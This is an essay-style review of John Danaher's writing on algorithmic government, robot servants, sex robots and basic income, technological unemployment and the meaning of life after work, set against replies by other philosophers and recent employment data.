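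The paper gives three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand. Companies and governments keep many of them secret. Machine-learning systems learn their own rules from data, and often nobody can say exactly why they produce a particular result. And programmers add new algorithms to old ones, so the outcome depends on interactions among many pieces of software. Danaher compares this with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns goods to wherever there is space. Workers understand the purpose of the system but cannot find anything without it.

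Danaher rejects "resistance", blocking or dismantling algocratic systems, mainly because they do too much good. They can help catch tax evaders and manage renewable energy, and they may be less biased than officials. They are also so common and so easy to overlook that removing them everywhere would be difficult.

"Accommodation" means keeping the algorithms while finding a way for people to participate. The simplest version is human review, which European data protection law already required for some automated decisions. Danaher objects that reviewers may not understand the system either. If they do, citizens will have to trust the reviewers, and epistocracy will have replaced algocracy. He repeats that modest enhancement would not close the gap between people and algorithms, and that sousveillance produces recordings but no explanations.

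He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the other algorithms. But most people would have to rely on someone else to build it, and they might simply do what it told them. Danaher points out that the best human-computer chess teams at the time did not have the strongest human players, who were too inclined to overrule the computer. Merging people's minds with the machines is too speculative, and might leave no separate individuals whose participation needed protecting.

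Danaher thinks that none of these solutions works alone, but that review and enhancement might work together. The law could limit governments to systems that the most capable people understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to that level. He doubts that enhancement technology will arrive in time. His case against relying on review alone is less convincing, since citizens already depend on experts to explain medicine, economics and the law. He replies that people should overcome this dependence if they can. But if a government that relies on experts can be legitimate now, an algorithm that independent experts can check may be legitimate too.

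### The Galway workshop

Danaher's Irish Research Council project at Galway was due to run until May 2017, according to his talk on the IEET site. In March 2016 the university held a workshop on what stands in the way of legitimate and effective government by algorithm. Danaher, Hogan and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Algorithmic governance*. The fifteen participants came from fields including law, computer science, philosophy and geography. Each had sent in five answers beforehand, and the organisers sorted 57 ideas into 12 kinds of barrier. At the workshop, the participants spent two hours writing down research that might help, passing the sheets round and adding to one another's suggestions.

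The barriers included opacity, politicians' uncritical enthusiasm for technology, excessive pessimism about it, programmers' ignorance of the law and officials' ignorance of computing. The group produced at least 48 research questions. One participant proposed an index that would rate the transparency of algorithms, as existing indexes do for governments. The group suggested case studies, surveys and interviews most often, about 30 times each, and experiments only eight times.

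The workshop produced a research agenda and did not test whether algorithms make government less legitimate. Fourteen of the fifteen participants worked at universities, and the organisers had not tried to include the minorities whom biased systems might harm most. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The agenda suggests that making algorithms easier to understand would solve only part of the problem, because officials and lawyers also need to know what to do with the explanations.

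### Are human decisions any easier to understand?

Chomanski (2022) makes the strongest reply to Danaher, arguing that Danaher compares real algorithms with idealised humans. Chomanski imagines a queen, Oona, who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A sage who never explains her reasoning starts to advise Oona, whose verdicts become more accurate. Most people would welcome this, and would also welcome it if Oona acquired an instinct for the right verdict that she couldn't put into words. Chomanski asks why they should object if Oona reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage, since in both cases she can't explain some of her verdicts.

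Judges' explanations can be unreliable too. Chomanski cites a study in which judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community when setting bail, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters have little reason to study how government works, because one vote hardly ever changes anything. They may therefore lose little if government uses algorithms they don't understand. Chomanski concludes that we should look at whether algorithms improve outcomes.

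This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human government is transparent. But a taxpayer selected by the audit system has much more reason to want an explanation than a voter who ignores it. Chomanski recognises part of this problem. He compares an algorithm that people can understand only after expensive training to a public meeting that they can reach only by helicopter, which the poor are least able to attend even when it is about poverty relief. The story of Oona also depends on auditors being able to measure accuracy. They can do so, at least roughly, for tax fraud, but not for a decision about how much tax people ought to pay.

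Chomanski also reads Danaher as accepting that outcomes alone should sometimes decide the matter, which overstates Danaher's position. Danaher says that deferring to an algorithm may be wise if we want better outcomes, but he treats those outcomes as one side of a trade-off.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. On this view, critics need a new argument against rule by algorithm. Volkov's argument matters most for a system that governs by itself. In the tax example, a human agency chose the algorithm and enforces the results, so the agency still has its duties to the taxpayer.

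Surveys can't settle the question either. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as accuracy and fairness. Public acceptance seems to depend on human involvement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered decisions made entirely by AI illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI assisted officials. This supports human review as a way to win consent, but it doesn't show that reviewers understand what they are approving.

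Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), asks what kind of explanation would give citizens some power over these systems. One popular method tells people what they would need to change to get a different result. The agency might tell the taxpayer that it would not have audited her if she had claimed less in expenses. She could then avoid an audit next year by giving up deductions she is entitled to. The explanation would help her, but it would also give the state more influence over her behaviour. Publishing the technical details would mostly help the experts who can read them, much as Danaher feared.

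Pamuk would instead have governments justify the whole system to the public, including its purpose, what it is designed to maximise and who gains or loses from it. A tax algorithm designed to find as many errors as possible might concentrate on small, simple returns, while one designed to recover the most money might concentrate on large ones. Voters can argue about that choice without understanding the software. This would not tell the taxpayer why the algorithm picked her, so it falls short of what Danaher asks for, but it would give citizens a say in the decision that matters most to them as voters.

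Governments can withhold even a basic explanation of how they use AI. Pamuk describes an American policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show the students the evidence against them or explain how it was using the AI. Understandable software would not have helped the students, because officials had chosen not to explain their decisions.

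## Robot servants, sex robots and a future without work

Software that selects tax returns does part of an inspector's job. In other essays, Danaher considers machines that would take over housework, sex work and, eventually, most paid work.

### A robot that wants to do the ironing

In his 2013 IEET essay on Steve Petersen, Danaher discusses robot servants that would be persons, with the same moral claims as human beings. He has no qualms about switching on his washing machine, but a machine with a mind like his own raises harder questions.

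Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine with dials that can make any possible person, organic or artificial. Parents do nothing wrong by having a child whose character they can't predict, so it seems acceptable to use the machine to make an unpredictable person, whether out of flesh or silicon. The operator might next set the dials to produce someone who enjoys healthy food and wants to do good. This doesn't seem to threaten the person's autonomy, since everyone starts life with strong inclinations they did not choose. Finally, the operator produces a robot that wants more than anything to serve people. It could get the same deep satisfaction from folding shirts that humans, because of evolution, get from food and sex.

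Danaher sets out the argument in four steps:

1. It is not wrong, other things being equal, for a person to have their deepest desires satisfied.
2. People could create an artificial person whose deepest desire was to serve them.
3. They could give that person the opportunity to do so.
4. So it is not wrong, other things being equal, to create such a person.

Premise (1) is about satisfying a desire that someone already has, while the conclusion is about creating the desire. A critic could agree that keeping the finished robot from ironing would be cruel and still think its makers should have designed it differently.

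The autonomy objection, which draws on Immanuel Kant, is that the makers treat the robot as a mere tool. Petersen replies that using someone is wrong only if it stops them from pursuing their own ends. Two friends who play squash, for example, use each other for exercise without wronging each other. The higher goods objection is that a life of laundry leaves out art, learning and the other things that make human lives go best. Petersen replies that a less good life is not necessarily a bad one, and that the makers did not take a better life away from the robot, since there was nobody to wrong before they made it.

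The slippery slope objection is that the owners of willing robots would grow callous towards people. Petersen trusts owners to tell the difference between robots and people, much as someone with one friend who likes haggis doesn't assume that all their friends do. This seems the weakest of the replies, because owners might know that people don't want to serve them and still get too used to giving orders.

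Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, had already answered the charge that this is slavery. He argued that slaves work against their will, whereas the robot does what it wants, like a retriever that loves to fetch. He accepted that it would be wrong to alter an existing person to make them servile. He took most seriously the objection that the same reasoning would let people engineer contented human servants, like the lower castes in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen also felt that this would be wrong, but he could not find an ethical theory that explained why and also ruled out robot servants. An Aristotelian, for instance, might say that humans have a natural way to flourish, but robots have only the purposes that people give them.

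The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have since argued that anyone who makes an AI with the moral standing of a human should design it to appreciate its own worth, a principle that could cover both cases. On this view, a robot that would give up anything for clean shirts values itself too little, and its contentment doesn't excuse its makers. The principle would still allow a robot that enjoys ironing but can refuse to do it.

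Danaher was drawn to the idea that well-being depends on the fit between a person's desires and the world, but he remained undecided about servants who are persons. He later defended ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot has significant moral status if it consistently behaves much as other beings with that status do, regardless of what happens inside it.

### Sex robots and sex work

In *Sex Work, Technological Unemployment and the Basic Income Guarantee*, an article in the IEET's journal, Danaher (2014) asked whether robots would put prostitutes out of work. He defined a sex robot as a physical or virtual artefact for sexual stimulation that has a human form, moves like a human and can, to some degree, interpret and respond to its surroundings. One early model, Roxxy, came with five personalities, but Danaher thought its resemblance to a person quite crude.

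Several writers, notably David Levy in the 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*, had suggested that sex robots would replace human sex workers. Danaher called this the displacement hypothesis and said it rested on two claims. One, the transference thesis, was that the reasons people pay for sex could also lead them to use a robot. The reasons Levy listed were the hope of an emotional bond, the desire for variety, the desire for sex without complications, and a lack of success in finding partners. Danaher thought that robots could meet most of these demands fairly easily, but that emotional bonds would require much better technology.

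The advantages thesis is that customers and suppliers would have reasons to prefer robots to human sex workers. Sex robots are usually legal where prostitution is not, and customers need not worry about trafficking. Robots might also carry less risk of infection if they are cleaned, and factories could make enough of them to meet demand.

Danaher thought this a reasonable case, but he argued that it was also a serious possibility that human sex work would remain competitive, which he called the resiliency hypothesis. The hypothesis depends partly on the human preference thesis, that most people would choose a human over a robot if all else were equal. He cited a Huffington Post/YouGov poll from early 2013, in which 9% of respondents said they would have sex with a robot, 81% said they would not and 10% were unsure. He also cited the "uncanny valley", the unease people may feel when something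 artificial looks almost human.

Danaher admits that the poll did not define a sex robot, that people may not answer such questions honestly, and that reluctance to have sex with a robot is not quite the same as a preference for humans. Only some people pay for sex, so a poll of the general public is weak evidence of what those customers would choose. Even 9% of adults could also be a large market.

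His other argument for the preference was that people care about where things come from. They value an original painting above a perfect copy, so they might value a human partner above an identical robot. In a summary of the article on the IEET site, Danaher reports the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's objection that this may beg the question. Caring about origins favours human sex workers only if customers want a human origin, which is the point in dispute. Danaher concedes that Hauskeller seems to be right and that the argument needs more evidence. He adds that if the preference is a prejudice, people may get over it.

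The resiliency hypothesis also depends on the increased supply thesis, which Danaher considers the more interesting half. If machines take more and more jobs, people will look for work that is easy to start, pays comparatively well and has customers who prefer humans. He argues that sex work meets all three conditions, so more people will enter it and adapt to compete with the robots. But if many people did, the extra competition would tend to lower the pay that attracted them. Danaher also considers who could still afford their services if so many people had lost their jobs. He replies that the same shortage of money would reduce demand for robots, and that human workers could cut their prices.

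Chatbots sold as companions have since attracted many users, some of whom say they are in love with one. Emotional attachment, which Danaher expected to be the hardest demand for a machine to meet, does not seem to require a humanlike body. This supports part of the transference thesis, but it doesn't show that sex workers are losing customers, because some chatbot users may never have considered paying for sex.

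Danaher uses both hypotheses to argue for a basic income, a regular payment to every individual with no means test and no requirement to work. If robots displace sex workers, those workers will need support, and because many keep their work secret, a payment to everyone may be the best way to reach them. If sex work survives, a basic income would protect people from entering it out of financial need. People who see nothing wrong with sex work still have a reason to support the payment, because sex workers often lack the legal protection other workers have.

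The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on predicting what customers will want. However, a basic income would weaken the resiliency hypothesis, since fewer people would need to turn to sex work. Danaher allows for this by saying only that, all else being equal, the loss of other jobs will force people to look for new ones.

### The case for technological unemployment

The increased supply thesis assumes that machines will take a large share of other jobs. Danaher examined that assumption in *Are we heading for technological unemployment?*, an essay from August 2014. The lasting job loss he had in mind might take the unemployment rate from 10% to 70% or more. In his reconstruction, the popular argument goes like this:

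1. Advances in technology are replacing more and more forms of existing human labour.
2. If technology replaces all existing forms of human labour, and people have no other work to go to, there will be technological unemployment.
3. So there will be technological unemployment.

Premise (2), which Danaher calls "nowhere to go", is hard to deny as he words it. He says that many economists reject it, but they reject a different claim, that people will have nowhere to go. The argument needs a further premise to establish that claim.

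Economists call the belief that automation causes lasting mass unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who protested against machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Machines make goods cheaper, so people buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, which creates work. The historical record seems to support the economists, since two centuries of automation have not produced lasting mass unemployment.

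Danaher takes five replies from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. One is that lower prices don't always raise demand enough to keep all the workers employed. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 lamps a day, and a new machine doubles what each worker can make. If the lower price leads customers to buy 2,000 lamps a day, the factory still needs all 100 workers. If they buy only 1,200, it needs 60. Brynjolfsson and McAfee use artificial lighting as an example because people need only so much of it.

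The other 40 workers could move to a new industry, but technology may improve faster than they can retrain. Danaher imagines encouraging his children to become software engineers, only for machines to overtake them before they qualify. New industries may also employ few people. Instagram and WhatsApp reached users around the world with small staffs, because copying software costs almost nothing and one company can serve a whole market.

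The reply to the historical record is that past technology may have improved slowly enough for workers to keep up, in which case the record is a poor guide to faster change. The last reply is a thought experiment about androids that could do everything people do, better and more cheaply, so that employers would have every reason to choose them. This shows that lasting technological unemployment is possible, but not that it is likely or near. Danaher called the whole argument plausible but reached no final conclusion.

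### Employment since the essay

The United States has not seen anything like the unemployment that Danaher described. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reported an unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. One economist explained that unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring because an ageing workforce and lower immigration reduce the number of new jobs the country needs.

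Office work shows clearer signs of trouble. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The researchers found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 trend. They attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

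The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, offers evidence more closely tied to AI. Among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

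These figures fit the worry about retraining better than the claim that people will have no other jobs to move into. So does McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues 2026), which estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

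In *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, Danaher argues that the threat of mass unemployment has been greatly exaggerated. He worries more that technology will take over the parts of a job that give people purpose and leave them with the rest.

### Losing work and losing meaning

In the 2014 essay, Danaher set aside whether lasting unemployment would be bad. He returned to the question in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), a journal paper that appeared in print in 2017. There he asked what people would do with their lives, leaving aside how society should share the wealth machines produce.

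Danaher defines work as using a skill for economic reward, so raising a child or tending a garden does not count. He thinks there are good reasons to welcome the end of work. Work limits people's freedom and takes up much of their time, and many don't enjoy it. He cites a 2013 Gallup survey in which only 13% of workers worldwide felt engaged by their jobs.

In an IEET essay on a paper by the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, Danaher acknowledged that work can offer more than money. It lets people become excellent at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain status. But he argued that people can get all of these from voluntary work and hobbies, and would do so more often if their jobs left them time.

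But machines may also outperform people at unpaid work. A chemist who no longer needs a salary might hope to spend her free time looking for a cancer drug. If machines can find better drugs without her, she can carry on, but her efforts will make no difference to patients. Danaher expects the same to happen in much of science and in attempts to help other people.

Whether this matters depends on what makes life meaningful. If feeling fulfilled is enough, the main danger is boredom, and Danaher suggests social networks and apps that turn activities into games could help. But he doubts it is enough. He thinks the life of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to roll a boulder uphill forever, would have little meaning even if Sisyphus enjoyed it. Danaher leans towards the view that a meaningful life brings about things of objective value. On that view, machines could make the world much better but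 people's lives less meaningful, because what happens would no longer depend on what people do. People might still create art and play games, but he thinks this would be a poorer existence.

His answer in the paper was that people could integrate with machines, using brain implants and other technology, so that they would still be the ones making discoveries and helping others. He also considered whether actions in a virtual world might give life enough meaning.

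Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, thinks that people could cope with the loss of work without becoming cyborgs. Unemployment is devastating now because it brings poverty, contempt and empty time, but in Danaher's future everyone would have enough money and nobody would have a job to be proud of. Hauskeller compares this with retirement, which most people learn to live with. He also argues that people could find meaning in what machines achieve, just as a great novel can add meaning to its readers' lives as well as its author's.

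Hauskeller is right that appreciation can be part of a meaningful life, but Danaher worries about people who can do little else. Retirement is also an imperfect comparison, since many retired people can look back on a career, and those who volunteer or help raise grandchildren still do things that others need.

### From cyborgs to games

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues against Danaher's own earlier solution, integration, on the grounds that it is a conservative strategy. If integration made people as useful as machines, it might draw them back into the work he wants them to escape. The technology might also arrive too late or not at all.

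He reaches a similar conclusion in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which compares two possible futures. In the Cyborg Utopia people merge with machines to stay relevant, and in the Virtual Utopia they retreat into worlds that technology creates and sustains. Danaher favours the Virtual Utopia. The IEET's *Does Life Have Meaning in a World Without Work?* (2015), a notice for a podcast with Danaher, had already mentioned both integration with technology and a life of games, so only his preference had changed.

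Danaher takes his account of games from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules that make the task harder. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. The friendships, skills and disappointments that come with playing can still be real.

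Danaher argues that games are well suited to a world in which machines do everything useful. A chess game between two friends still has a point when a machine can play better than any human, because the friends are not playing to produce the best possible moves. He also argues that games let people practise a craft for its own sake. A furniture maker who needs to earn a living may have to cut corners, while someone who makes chairs as a game can spend a month on one joint.

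Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree with Danaher that widespread automation would create an "achievement gap", in which people no longer play an important part in producing valuable results. But they reject games as the remedy, and think a life without paid work could still be meaningful enough in other ways. Danaher's case for games is strongest if machines take over every useful activity, and weaker if people can still comfort a friend or bring up a child better than a machine can.

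In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) is more concerned with the years before any such future arrives, when some people have lost their work to AI but many others still have jobs. Hauskeller's reassurance does not apply to this period, because people would not all be in the same situation. Scripter grants that people can find meaning outside work, and perhaps better meaning, as Danaher claims, but he denies that this makes up for what they lose.

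One reason is that society still treats a job as a sign of success, so people who lose theirs may see themselves as failures. Another is that some kinds of meaning build up over a lifetime. A translator who has spent twenty years learning her trade cannot replace the meaning it gave her by joining a choir, however much she enjoys singing. This is a good objection to Danaher's suggestion that hobbies and voluntary work could supply the same goods, though it leaves open whether people who grew up without work would miss it.

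Judging by the American figures, the first people affected may be those who never start a career. A graduate who cannot find an office job has no twenty-year career to lose, so Scripter's point about accumulated meaning applies less to her than to the translator, but people will still ask her what she does for a living.
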